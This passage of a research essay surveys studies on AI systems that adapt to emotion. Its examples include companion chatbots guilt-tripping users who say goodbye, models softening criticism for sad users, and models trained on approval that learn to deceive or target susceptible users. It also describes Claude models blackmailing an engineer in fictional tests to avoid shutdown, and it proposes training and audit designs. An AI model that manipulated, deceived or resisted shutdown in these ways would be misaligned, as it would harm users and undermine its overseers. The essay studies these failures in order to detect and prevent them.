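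GPT-4 Turbo dates from 2023 and is several generations behind current models. A newer model might make better use of the data, or might be so persuasive without the data that adding it makes little difference. A change of opinion also isn't evidence of exploitation by itself, since some participants may have accepted a good argument. The researchers recorded opinions straight after each conversation and did not ask participants a week later whether they were content with how the chatbot had influenced them.

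### Companions that will not let people leave

The evidence of exploitation is clearer for companion apps, which offer chatbots as friends or romantic partners and respond to what users type, not to their bodies. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when a user says goodbye. In three sets of chat records, between 11% and 23% of conversations included a farewell, and longer conversations were more likely to include one. A farewell is therefore a sign that someone who has been enjoying the conversation is about to leave.

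The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular apps. In 200 conversations on each app, it exchanged four messages with a companion and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies to the goodbye were manipulative, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Other replies implied that the companion would suffer if left alone, or hinted at something the user would miss. Because every conversation was new and short, the audit measured the apps' default behavior and not how they treat someone who has confided in a companion for a year. It also can't establish whether the companies designed these replies or their models learned them in training.

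To test whether such replies work, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 people talk for fifteen minutes to a companion built on GPT-4. Each person then sent a farewell, received one of six replies, and could either leave or keep chatting. Another 1,137 people each read one of these exchanges and said how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
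|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains of not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Protests that it is too early to leave | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Begs the user to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

In a second experiment, people who heard that the companion had one more thing to say were more curious than those who got a neutral farewell, but they didn't expect to enjoy continuing any more, so enjoyment was not why they stayed. Anger explained some of the extra messages but not the extra time, because annoyed people tended to tell the chatbot off and leave. Guilt explained neither, perhaps because people felt they owed little to a companion they had met fifteen minutes earlier. Many were just being polite. Of the continued conversations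 that the researchers read, 43% included a polite reply and 75% included another statement that the person wanted to leave.

Kleinberg and colleagues' model predicts something close to this for a serial full of cliffhangers, where readers spend more time reading without getting more value from it. But the amounts of time here were small, and the participants were paid to talk to a companion they had not chosen.

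The last column of the table matters to anyone who wants to train on later judgement. Promising one more thing kept people longest, but it did not make readers of the exchange more inclined to quit the app. A developer who looked only at cancellations would conclude that the most effective tactic was harmless. The same readers rated that reply as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, so asking them directly revealed a concern that their intentions to quit did not.

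*The Bots of Persuasion* (Genç, Niforatos and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on charitable giving, found a similar split between what people did and what they thought. In it, 360 people each talked to one of eight charity chatbots, which were optimistic or pessimistic, authoritative or submissive, and emotional or rational. The chatbot's overall personality did not affect decisions about donating. But people who talked to a pessimistic chatbot felt worse, trusted it less and cared less about the cause, and still tended to give more. The mechanism is unclear, since people who trusted their chatbot more were also more likely to give. If the hospice charity trained an assistant on donations alone, the assistant could learn to write gloomier letters that leave donors liking the hospice less.

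### Sympathy in place of criticism

A system that responds to emotion can also fail people by going easy on them, and with a writing assistant the person at risk is the writer. Suppose the writer of the widower story mentions feeling lonely and then asks whether the ending works. If it doesn't, the assistant may be too gentle to say so.

*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (Li, Menon and colleagues, 2026) examines sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they would like to hear. The researchers took 200 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Seven models first judged each post as the account of an unnamed narrator, then answered it as a message from the user. In one post, a juror recognized the defendant as a bully from college, kept quiet about it and pushed for a conviction. One model called the unnamed narrator's conduct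 highly unethical. Its criticism was milder when it took the juror to be the user, and milder still after a note that the user had been feeling sad.

When the models addressed the user directly, they withheld between 28% and 46% of the critical judgements they had made about narrators. Part of that gap may exist because the researchers asked for an evaluation only in the version about a narrator. The effect of emotion is easier to interpret, since the two conditions differed only in the added note about the user's mood. Telling the models that the user was lonely raised the rate of withheld criticism by an average of 12.9 percentage points, while distress raised it by 10.3 points and joy by 7.8. Since even happy users got softer treatment, some of the effect seems to come from any mention of feelings rather than from vulnerability.

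Li and colleagues also tested the models on 400 posts that defended unpopular opinions. When the user was unhappy, the models seldom switched from disagreeing to agreeing, but instead stopped taking a position. GPT-4o did this most. When the user was angry, the share of its disagreements that turned into non-committal replies rose by 63 percentage points. Writers may find such evasion harder to notice than flattery, because a reply that discusses "the many ways to end a story" can seem balanced.

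The models differed a good deal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely reacted to a background note about the user's feelings, but it withheld criticism 16 points more often when users told it directly that they were distressed. Newer versions have replaced several of these models, and nobody in the study asked for comments on a draft, so the figures can't be applied directly to writing assistants.

Calling this exploitation would be a stretch, because friends also hold back criticism when someone is low, and the experiment gives no sign that the models gained anything from doing so. The harm is that a writer who asked for a judgement gets comfort instead. An assistant could offer both by being kind about the bereavement while still giving a clear judgement of the ending.

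Training a model to sound caring can also make it less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, rewrote the chatbot replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer without changing their content. They then fine-tuned five models on the results, without rewarding the models for pleasing people. On questions of fact and medicine, the warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed sadness, the difference was 11.9 points. Two models trained on cold rewrites of the same conversations did about as well as before, or better, so the warmth seems to have caused the extra errors, not the retraining.

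### Training on approval

Training a model to win approval rewards it for finding people who will approve of the wrong things. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with a small model, Llama 3 8B. A second language model simulated the users and gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, and the researchers repeatedly retrained the first model on those ratings.

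In one setting, users told the chatbot about temptations such as taking drugs. Most approved of sound advice, but a minority approved of encouragement to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage that minority and give everyone else sound advice, even when the minority made up only 2% of users. It could identify these users from background details, and the effect persisted when those details did not describe them as gullible.

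Some invented numbers show why training finds this strategy. Suppose sound advice wins approval from 80% of ordinary users and 40% of susceptible ones, while encouragement wins approval from 10% and 90%. With 2% of users susceptible, the approval rates are:

| What the model does | Ordinary users | Susceptible users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises everyone soundly | 80% | 40% | 79.2% |
| Encourages everyone | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
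| Encourages only susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

Targeting is ahead by one percentage point, which would look like a modest improvement on a developer's chart. If an assistant wrote to fifty thousand donors this way, the 2% would be a thousand people.

The usual remedies did not work reliably. Mixing in conversations from safety training made little difference to the harmful behaviour, even when these made up three-quarters of the data. The researchers also had another model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. This helped in some settings, but in one where the chatbot failed to book a ticket, it learned a subtler harmful behaviour, talking users out of the trip instead of lying that the booking had gone through. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the model that targeted 2% of users, because it scored no differently than before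 training.

These results are two years old and come from small models. Williams and colleagues also simulated the susceptible users, so the experiment shows what models can learn to do through training if such people exist, but it doesn't measure how common they are. Two later cases involve real users.

Meta trained a model on the hearts that people leave on its answers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, the most strongly trained version earned 28% more hearts in a live test with at least a million prompts for each version. Hearts are rare, so this was an increase from about 10 to 13 per 10,000 messages. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The model's tone also became bubblier, and its helpfulness scores fell by 16%.

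The model also began to say "bye" four times as often, sometimes when the user had shown no wish to leave. People tend to give a heart reaction as they end a conversation, and the model learned this association. For similar reasons, it asked about half as many follow-up questions. Meta's model therefore pushed users to end conversations, whereas the companion apps discouraged them from leaving. What a model learns depends on when the signal occurs as well as on what it is supposed to measure. If readers' pulses rise near the end of any appeal letter because they are about to decide whether to give, an assistant trained on pulse could learn to write letters that constantly seem to be ending.

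The second case is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not isolate the effect of the ratings.

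Before the release, the automated tests looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and released it based on the test and trial results. OpenAI says nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. But The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone called it too sycophantic, and that managers released it because users in the trial came back more often.

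The problem probably began before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025) reports that OpenAI's leaders were already receiving strange emails in March from people who believed ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had.

Both cases show what can happen when a developer collects people's immediate judgments. They aren't evidence against sensors in particular, since people choose to give a heart reaction or a thumbs-up. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone who gives a thumbs-up to advice about leaving a job hasn't yet acted on it. A change in heart rate comes even sooner, before the reader has had time to form an opinion.

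### Adaptation that people choose

The sixth companion app in the audit, Flourish, produced no manipulative replies to 200 goodbyes. It is designed to support users' wellbeing, so it responds to their feelings as much as the others do. But it belongs to a public benefit corporation and sold no premium extras at the time, so the company had less to gain from keeping people online. Flourish shows that a chatbot can respond to emotion without using it to keep people online, though a single app isn't enough to tell whether the business model or the design made the difference.

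Software can also turn emotion down at the user's request. Rochi, Schubert and Gebhardt (2026), in *Learned Parametric Emotion Editing*, built a filter for people who want to spend less time on Instagram. It alters the colour, contrast and sharpness of videos as they play to make them less stirring. In a test with 54 people, viewers rated the edited images as less arousing than the originals. Switching the screen to grey had about the same effect, but people thought the filter's images looked better. The filter does not sense the viewer, and the test did not measure whether people put their phones down sooner. Rochi and colleagues cite an earlier, much slower version of the idea that did reduce the time people spent on a feed.

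Some systems use bodily data to help users reach their own goals. Wei and colleagues cite chatbots that use wearable sensors to help people with stress, sleep or excessive phone use, and regard them as evidence that sensing is valuable when people choose or accept it. A reader who puts on a sensor for an interactive ghost story is in much the same position as these users. The donor with the smartwatch is in a different position, because the charity uses the donor's pulse to pursue a goal that the charity has set.

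The charity also might not gain much from watching donors. Wei and colleagues cite large studies, two of them led by Kobi Hackenburg, which found that tailoring messages to individuals added little to a strong generic prompt. If one good letter works nearly as well as fifty thousand personal ones, the charity has less to gain from exploiting donors' emotions, and the chatbot's extra persuasiveness in virtual reality more likely came from its blunter style. But the evidence is mixed. Wei and colleagues also cite research in which messages matched to people's personalities did better than generic ones, and a debate experiment in which GPT-4 beat human opponents when it had basic facts about the person it was arguing with. And a person's age stays the same throughout a conversation, while their pulse changes from one sentence to the next, so even if tailoring to facts like age adds little, tailoring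 to pulse could still add a lot.

### What the studies leave untested

None of these studies trained a writing model on readers' bodily reactions, so none followed such a model's readers over months or years. Wei and colleagues fed bodily data into single conversations but did not train on that data. Williams and colleagues trained on approval from simulated users, while Meta and OpenAI trained on ratings that real users chose to give. All of them studied chatbots, where the person who types is also the person who reacts. But someone who reads a letter written with an assistant may never have used the assistant, and cannot ask it what it is doing.

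In a long trial, donors might learn to distrust a hospice whose letters always alarm them, so that the letters lose their effect and the donors stop giving. Alternatively, the assistant might keep finding new ways to alarm donors faster than they learn. Donations in the first month would look much the same in both cases. The difference would appear only later, in cancelled standing orders and in what donors said once they knew how the letters worked.

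## How a model could be trained to respect the difference

To get an assistant that writes draft A and not draft B, a developer could train it on what readers say once they know how a letter worked, and give less weight to their bodily reactions. This design has six steps. Researchers have tested something close to most of them, though rarely on writing, and combining them is a proposal.

| Step | What researchers have tested |
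|---|---|
| 1. Collect reactions, first ratings and later judgements of the same drafts | Each kind of feedback separately |
| 2. Train a separate model to predict each | Models of first preferences between stories, but not of later endorsement |
| 3. Bar drafts that deceive or pressure readers | All-or-nothing checks on a writer's instructions, but not on honesty |
| 4. Reward predicted endorsement | Feedback given after simulated outcomes, for shopping and similar advice |
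| 5. Match the emotional course the writer asked for | Stories steered by language models that stand in for readers |
| 6. Teach the assistant the reasons | Ethical dilemmas, but not appeals or fiction |

### Three kinds of feedback on the same drafts

The developer starts with pairs of drafts that answer the same request, such as two hospice letters, one of which contains invented details. A small group of volunteers reads the drafts sentence by sentence while wearing sensors. A larger group reads them normally, rates them immediately, and about a week later answers the endorsement protocol's questions.

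The developer should store each draft with the facts the writer supplied and a note of where the text will appear. A model given only the text of draft B cannot tell that the daughter is invented, so it cannot predict how readers will feel when they find out.

A developer would need to collect many later judgements. Showing reliably that 54% of readers endorse one letter and 44% endorse another takes roughly 390 readers for each letter. A reward model can be trained with fewer readers per draft because it learns from patterns across thousands of pairs. Even so, 4,000 pairs with ten readers per draft would require 80,000 judgements.

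The developer then trains three models, one each to predict reactions, first ratings and later endorsement. A single model trained on a blend of all three would hide the cases where these measures disagree, which are the most useful ones. If the models predict high first ratings and low endorsement for a new draft, the developer should send it to real readers next.

The reaction model has to cope with people who feel something and don't show it. Wang and colleagues have a method for a similar problem with copied answers. They assume that a person copies an answer only if they like it and are also inclined to copy, and they train one model to predict each. Suppose the models put the chance of liking at 60% and the chance of copying at 30%. If the person copies nothing, the chance that they liked the answer anyway is

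$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.7}{1 - 0.6 \times 0.3} \approx 0.51$$

so the method counts the missing copy as about half a like instead of a dislike. It could treat a missing smile in the same way. Wang and colleagues prove that their training objective is unbiased if the estimated probabilities are right, which is a lot to ask, and they tested it by hiding ratings in existing data. Their method also takes every copy as a sign of liking. The equivalent assumption about faces is false, since people smile at their own image in a webcam.

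### Predicting which text people prefer

Reward models for creative writing have improved quickly, but their accuracy depends heavily on their training data. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests 21 models on 1,800 pairs of texts, from poems to advertising copy. The texts in each pair were matched for accuracy, grammar and length, and trained annotators had preferred one for its creativity, style or emotional effect. The common type of reward model, which outputs only a score, agreed with the annotators 52.7% of the time on average. General language models used as judges agreed 53.9% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

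One model that writes out its reasoning before it chooses reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese. The paper's abstract compares that 81.8% with the averages for the other types of model, which makes reasoning models as a group look better than they were. The three reasoning models tested averaged about 65% across the two languages.

The common type of reward model can do much better with suitable training. One of the four that *Beyond Correctness* covers was built for mathematics. In *LitBench* (2025), a model of this type trained on people's preferences between stories agreed with human choices 78% of the time, slightly more often than the best reasoning model in that study. But those preferences come from Reddit upvotes, so they partly reflect what is popular there.

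For *Rewarding Creativity* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026), professional screenwriters picked the better story continuation in more than 4,000 pairs. The screenwriters didn't give reasons, so the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro write an analysis of each pair. They kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdict matched the screenwriter's regardless of which story came first, and trained a reward model to produce analyses like them. After further training on the remaining pairs and on pairs where several language models agreed, the reward model matched screenwriters' choices 68% of the time. A story-writing model trained on its verdicts beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on overall story quality.

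Gemini's analyses are plausible explanations of other people's choices, much like the reasons people gave for choosing photographs they had not picked. The analyses may help a reward model predict verdicts even if they don't show why a screenwriter preferred a scene.

*UniCreative* (2026) argues for comparing two texts instead of scoring one, because "8 out of 10" means little without a reference point and because comparison makes it harder for a model to do well by being wordy. The endorsement protocol also produces comparisons, since readers choose which version they would rather have received.

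All of these models predict what people prefer on first reading. Researchers could use the same techniques to train a model on what readers endorse later, but how accurate it would be is unknown.

### The objective in symbols

With the models trained, the developer can state what the assistant should aim for:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[\,e(x,y) - \lambda\, d(x,y)\,\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) \qquad \text{subject to } v(x,y)=0$$

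- *x* is the writer's request, including the facts, the place where the text will appear and any emotional course the writer wants. *y* is a draft.
- *π* is the assistant, and 𝔼 takes the average over requests and drafts.
- *e* is the predicted share of all readers who would be moved and, after disclosure, content to have been moved that way. It runs from 0 to 1.
- *d* is the average gap between the emotional course that the reaction model predicts and the one the writer asked for, also from 0 to 1.
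- *λ* sets how much that gap matters. It is zero if the writer asked for no particular course.
- KL measures how far the assistant has drifted from the model it started as, *π*₀, and *β* sets the penalty for drifting.
- *v* is 1 if the draft deceives or pressures its readers, and 0 if it doesn't.

Measured emotion affects the score only through *d*, so a draft scores lower if it provokes a stronger reaction than the writer wanted. Li and colleagues' steering system for stories already works this way, though it handles one feeling at a time. The developer can also use the sensor recordings to decide which passages of a long text to ask readers about.

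The right *λ* depends on how much authority the writer has over what readers feel, so it should be high for the widower story and low for the hospice letter.

Here is how the objective would score three letters with *λ* at 0.2. The numbers are illustrative, and the endorsement figures come from the protocol's example.

| | Draft A | Draft B | Dull letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured emotion, out of 100 | 55 | 80 | 15 |
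| First rating, out of 10 | 7.0 | 7.5 | 4.0 |
| Predicted endorsement, *e* | 0.54 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Gap from the requested course, *d* | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| *e* − 0.2*d* | 0.52 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Deceives or pressures readers, *v* | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Final place | First | Barred | Second |

Draft B ranks first on both measured emotion and first ratings but second on endorsement, behind draft A, and the constraint then removes draft B.

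The constraint matters most when readers endorse a deceptive draft. Suppose draft B converts its readers as thoroughly as it converted the retired teacher, and 70% endorse it even after learning that the daughter is invented. Its score rises to 0.63, ahead of draft A. If the developer deducted 0.1 for deception, draft B would still win by 0.01. If the developer instead gives every barred draft −1, every honest draft will beat it, because honest drafts can only score between −0.2 and 1.

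*RLMR* (2025) tests a similar all-or-nothing rule. It combines a reward model for writing quality with a second model that lists the request's constraints and passes a text only if it meets every one. The researchers reasoned that partial credit would teach the assistant to sacrifice one constraint for another. Human or automated checks for honesty would be harder to build. A model can compare a letter with the fundraiser's list of facts and detect that the daughter isn't on it, but assessing the guilt line takes judgement, and a dishonest fundraiser can add the daughter to the list.

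Even a score of −1 doesn't completely rule out failing drafts during training, because training maximizes an average. Suppose a bolder style raises most letters from 0.52 to 0.54 but produces a lie in one letter out of a hundred. The average is then about 0.525, so training still favors the bolder style. The developer therefore also needs to run the check on finished drafts and discard any that fail before the writer sees them.

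### The best of sixteen drafts

A weak proxy does some good when a developer uses it gently. Suppose the assistant writes 16 drafts of the hospice letter and picks the one with the highest heart-rate score. Assume that heart-rate scores and endorsement both follow bell curves, with a correlation of *ρ* between them. The expected gain in endorsement, in standard deviations above an average draft, is

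$$\text{gain} = \rho \times c_n$$

where *c* is the expected value of the largest of *n* random draws from a standard bell curve. For 16 draws it is 1.77. With a correlation of 0.25, which is what Riese and colleagues found between suspense and pupil size for Storm's novella, the gain is 0.25 × 1.77, or about 0.44. Choosing on endorsement itself would gain 1.77, four times as much.

The same assumptions allow a rough comparison with reward models. For two drafts picked at random, a proxy puts them in the right order with probability

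$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

A correlation of 0.25 gives 58% agreement. The 68% agreement with screenwriters implies a correlation of about 0.54 and a gain of 0.95, and *LitBench*'s 78% implies a gain of 1.36. These estimates are probably too high, because test sets tend to leave out nearly tied pairs. The gains are also in first preference.

In this idealized setting, choosing from more drafts always helps a little, and choosing from 1,000 would raise the gain from 0.44 to 0.81. But real drafts don't all follow one bell curve. Suppose, again for illustration, that one draft in a thousand contains an invention like the daughter, which adds 3 standard deviations to its heart-rate score and subtracts 4 from its endorsement.

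| Drafts to choose from | 16 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the winner contains an invention | 1% | 33% | 83% |
| Average gain in endorsement | 0.38 | −0.7 | −2.8 |
| Average gain if a check removes every invention | 0.44 | 0.81 | 0.96 |

Inventions are so rare that the correlation across all drafts falls only from 0.25 to 0.24. A developer who measured it on a few hundred drafts would see nothing wrong. But the harder the assistant searches for a high score, the more likely it is to find the few drafts where the score is most misleading.

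Reinforcement learning can do worse, because it changes how often each kind of draft appears. Once a few letters with invented children have been rewarded, the assistant writes more of them, and they are no longer one in a thousand. The KL penalty slows this down, but it penalizes drift towards better letters in the same way.

Something milder may have happened when Li and colleagues compared an ordinary model with their rebuilt version of SWAG, an earlier story-writing method. SWAG's stories followed human patterns of suspense and humour less closely than the ordinary model's did, and removing its DPO stage closed part of the gap. Li and colleagues suggest that this stage had pushed the model too hard towards following instructions, at the expense of natural storytelling.

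### Feedback with hindsight

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the closest test of rewarding later judgement. They argue that a person who rates advice straight away has to guess how it will turn out, and that the advice itself influences the guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards a chatbot for making people optimistic. In their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, they show the rater a simulated outcome before asking for a rating.

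In the main task, a shopper needs a product with a certain feature, such as a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see a table with the prices and eight features of three products, but the shopper has to ask the chatbot about them. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the shopper, and buying a product without the feature is worth −1. A suitable product is worth the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowers the value. Two other tasks, on restaurants and university courses, follow the same pattern.

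A larger language model, Llama 3.1 70B, simulated both the shopper and the outcome of the purchase. The simulated shopper talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy, learned whether the product had the feature, and then chose which of two conversations had served it better. The researchers gathered 10,000 such comparisons per task for training. For the ordinary method, the simulated shopper compared the conversations before learning whether the product had the feature.

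Under ordinary training, the shopper's satisfaction rose steadily while the real value of its purchases fell below zero. The chatbot learned to make false claims, such as saying that televisions had 8K resolution when none did. Under training with hindsight, satisfaction and value rose together. Two hundred people then tried the trained chatbots, half using each kind.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
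|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the decision, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Real value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost identical ratings for immediate satisfaction, so a company that collected only those ratings could not have told the chatbots apart. Training a model with hindsight only on shopping also made it less prone to making things up on general tests. Its average score rose from 0.44 to 0.50, compared with 0.43 after ordinary training.

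This supports the case for asking donors after disclosure. A donor who has just read draft B rates it while believing the daughter is real, just as the shopper rates the chatbot while believing the television has an 8K screen. But the shopping task is easier than the hospice letter. The researchers told participants what to want, so nobody's values could change during the conversation, and no real money was at stake. Researchers can also check a table to see whether the television was suitable, but they have no comparable way to determine whether the widower story was worth the distress.

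The method's main safeguard also carries over only in part. The simulated outcome depends only on which product the shopper bought, not on what the chatbot said about it, so the chatbot gains nothing by misdescribing the product. For a letter, the outcome that matters is its effect on the reader. A simulator has to read the letter to predict that effect, and clever wording could skew its prediction. The disclosure can stay independent of the letter, because a person writes it from the facts. A developer could therefore use simulated readers to screen out letters that lose their appeal once the facts are known, and ask real readers about everything else. In *Beyond Correctness*, language models acting as judges did little better than chance, which is another reason not to rely on simulated readers for matters of taste.

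Hindsight can also help to find the sentence at fault. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, trained models on the messages that users send after an answer, such as a complaint that it was too long. They compared the probability the model gave to each word of its answer before and after it saw the complaint:

$$A_i = \log \frac{\text{probability of word } i \text{ given the request and the complaint}}{\text{probability of word } i \text{ given the request alone}}$$

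Training makes words with negative values less likely. After training on 14,000 real conversations, two of four models improved on a creative-writing test, one from 13.7 to 16.2 and the other from 8.2 to 10.0. The remaining two stayed about the same.

Those complaints came from the assistant's user, who here is the writer. A developer could try using a reader's objection instead. If a donor writes that the charity made up a child, the model's probability for "daughter" might fall from 20% to 2%, giving the word a value of −2.3, while the probabilities for the sentences about the real patient would hardly change. This method would penalize the false sentence without needing a sensor, and it would also work for a false statistic that caused no emotional reaction. It is untested, and any mistake in the reader's reasons would carry over into the training.

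### Teaching the reasons

Rewards and examples alone don't determine which rule an assistant learns. If draft A always beats draft B in training, the assistant might conclude that it should not invent facts, that appeal letters shouldn't mention children, or that calm letters are better. The last two rules would fit the training data but fail on an honest letter about a dying child.

One remedy is to teach the principle directly. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of misbehaviour. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar situations reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also explained its decision in terms of its values, the rate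 fell to about 3%.

A data set less like the test worked as well, though it was 28 times smaller than the largest set of direct examples. In it, a user faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. The resulting model also did best on a broader audit of its conduct. The quality of the advice was crucial. Before training, Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution more closely, and without that revision the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

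A developer of a writing assistant could build a similar set of dilemmas. For example, a fundraiser asks whether it would hurt to add an invented child to a true story, a memoirist wants to merge two sisters into one, and a best man is considering telling a secret that would get a big reaction. In each case, the assistant would explain what readers or listeners would mind and why, and suggest a version that still moves them. The developer would then check whether the assistant follows the same advice when it writes letters itself.

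Training a model on documents about the principles can help if it comes before the examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different sets of rules, then fine-tuned them identically, and the models learned different values. Documents explaining that emotional appeals should fit the facts might therefore lead an assistant to draw the right conclusion when draft A wins.

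Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of such teaching lasted through later reinforcement learning, but this later training also rewarded harmless behaviour. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from exploiting a flawed reward when training encourages it to. Even an assistant that had learned why it shouldn't invent a daughter could start doing so after thousands of rounds of training scored by heart rate.

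Results from the same company seven months later are less encouraging. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that training directly on situations like the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. So an assistant that has learned to write honest hospice letters may still invent a bereaved customer for an insurance advertisement. The developer should keep some kinds of writing out of the training data to test for this, and should keep checking finished drafts even if the assistant can explain the rule well.

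## How to audit an assistant, and what the law requires

A developer who checks their own assistant has reasons to be lenient. Regulators, journalists or the hospice's trustees could run five tests themselves, although some need the developer's help. The failure conditions in the table are proposals, and trustees may want stricter ones.

| Test | Comparison | Measure | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
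| Removing the signal | Letters adapted to the donor's own pulse, a stranger's pulse or no pulse | Donations and later endorsement | The donor's own pulse raises donations but not endorsement |
| Disclosure | Readers who learn how a letter works and readers who don't, for the assistant's letter and an honest human one | Share of readers content with how the letter moved them | Disclosure costs the assistant's letter at least ten points more than the human one |
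| Delayed re-contact | Answers after a week and after six months, for both letters | Endorsement and cancelled standing orders | The assistant's letter loses clearly more support than the human one |
| Factual distortion | Letters from the same facts at five levels of emotional force | False or misleading claims per letter | Any invented fact, or more misleading claims as the force rises |
| Vulnerable readers | Recently bereaved donors and others, each receiving either letter | Extra donations and endorsement | The extra money comes mainly from bereaved donors, and they endorse the letter less |

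### Removing the signal

Before their main experiment, in which a chatbot with heart and pupil data changed more people's opinions, Wei and colleagues ran a smaller test that an auditor could copy. They collected 63 remarks from five people, each paired with a raised heart rate and the emotion the person reported. A language model then answered the remarks with or without the bodily data, and with or without an instruction to use the data. Four researchers judged whether each reply was adapted to the speaker's emotion, without knowing which condition had produced it. The table shows how many of the 252 judgements in each condition were "yes".

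| | With the instruction | Without the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| With bodily data | 251 (99.6%) | 7 (2.8%) |
| Without bodily data | 38 (15.1%) | 18 (7.1%) |

Testing the data and the instruction in every combination separates their effects, which the main experiment could not do. Adding the data raised the share of replies that looked adapted by more than 84 percentage points when the model had the instruction, but didn't raise it at all without the instruction. An auditor therefore has to check both what data a system receives and what the developer has told it to do with them. However, a model trained on readers' reactions might learn to use such data without being instructed to.

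The design does not show whether the data have to be accurate. A model given the instruction but no data had nothing to adapt to, and any plausible numbers might have produced replies that looked emotional. The audit therefore also needs letters adapted to a stranger's pulse. If donors respond equally to these and to letters adapted to their own pulse, the system gains nothing from knowing how they feel. The judges also assessed only how the replies read, so the audit needs to measure what donors do.

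An outsider can run part of this test on the hospice's web page by putting the smartwatch on someone else. An assistant that learned from readers' reactions during training is harder to test because there is no live signal to remove. The auditor would have to compare it with a version trained without those reactions, which only the developer can supply.

### How many readers a test needs

Suppose the auditor wants to compare the share of people who change their minds, or donate, in two groups of different readers. The number needed in each group is roughly

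$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where the two *p*s are the expected shares. The constant 7.85 gives the auditor an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none.

An audit needs about 48 readers per group to detect a gap in opinion change as large as the one Wei and colleagues found (53% against 26%). But small studies that find an effect tend to overstate it. Detecting half that gap would take about 190 readers per group, and detecting a five-point gap would take about 1,280.

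Larger groups of readers matter most when an assistant appears to pass. With 48 readers per group, the margin of error is about 19 points either way, so an audit could find no difference even when a serious one exists. An auditor should clear an assistant only if the whole plausible range for the difference is below the threshold for failure.

### Disclosure and delay

Auditors should randomly choose which readers learn how a letter works. Wei and colleagues recommend this change to their own experiment, in which everyone learned about the sensing halfway through. It's also worth copying their condition from one of the later conversations, where participants believed the chatbot could read their signals when it was receiving none. This lets an auditor separate the effect of feeling watched from the effect of the adaptation.

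The human letter provides a baseline because learning about any technique may put readers off a little. Suppose disclosure lowers the share of contented readers from 62% to 54% for the human letter and from 70% to 24% for the assistant's. The assistant's letter loses 46 points and the human letter loses 8, so only the difference of 38 points counts against the assistant's letter.

For the delayed test, the auditor should show readers the letter again, since many will have forgotten it after six months. Some readers should get only the six-month questions, in case answering after a week affects what people say later. Readers who don't reply are a bigger problem. If 300 of 1,000 readers reply and 240 of those are content, the auditor should report both figures: 80% of those who replied and 24% of everyone asked. Cancelled standing orders are useful because the charity's records cover the donors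 who don't reply.

### Facts under emotional pressure

To test for distortion, the auditor gives the assistant a fixed list of facts about a patient and asks for letters ranging from plain to as moving as possible. Two people who don't know how moving each letter was meant to be then mark every claim as supported by the list, contradicted by it or missing from it.

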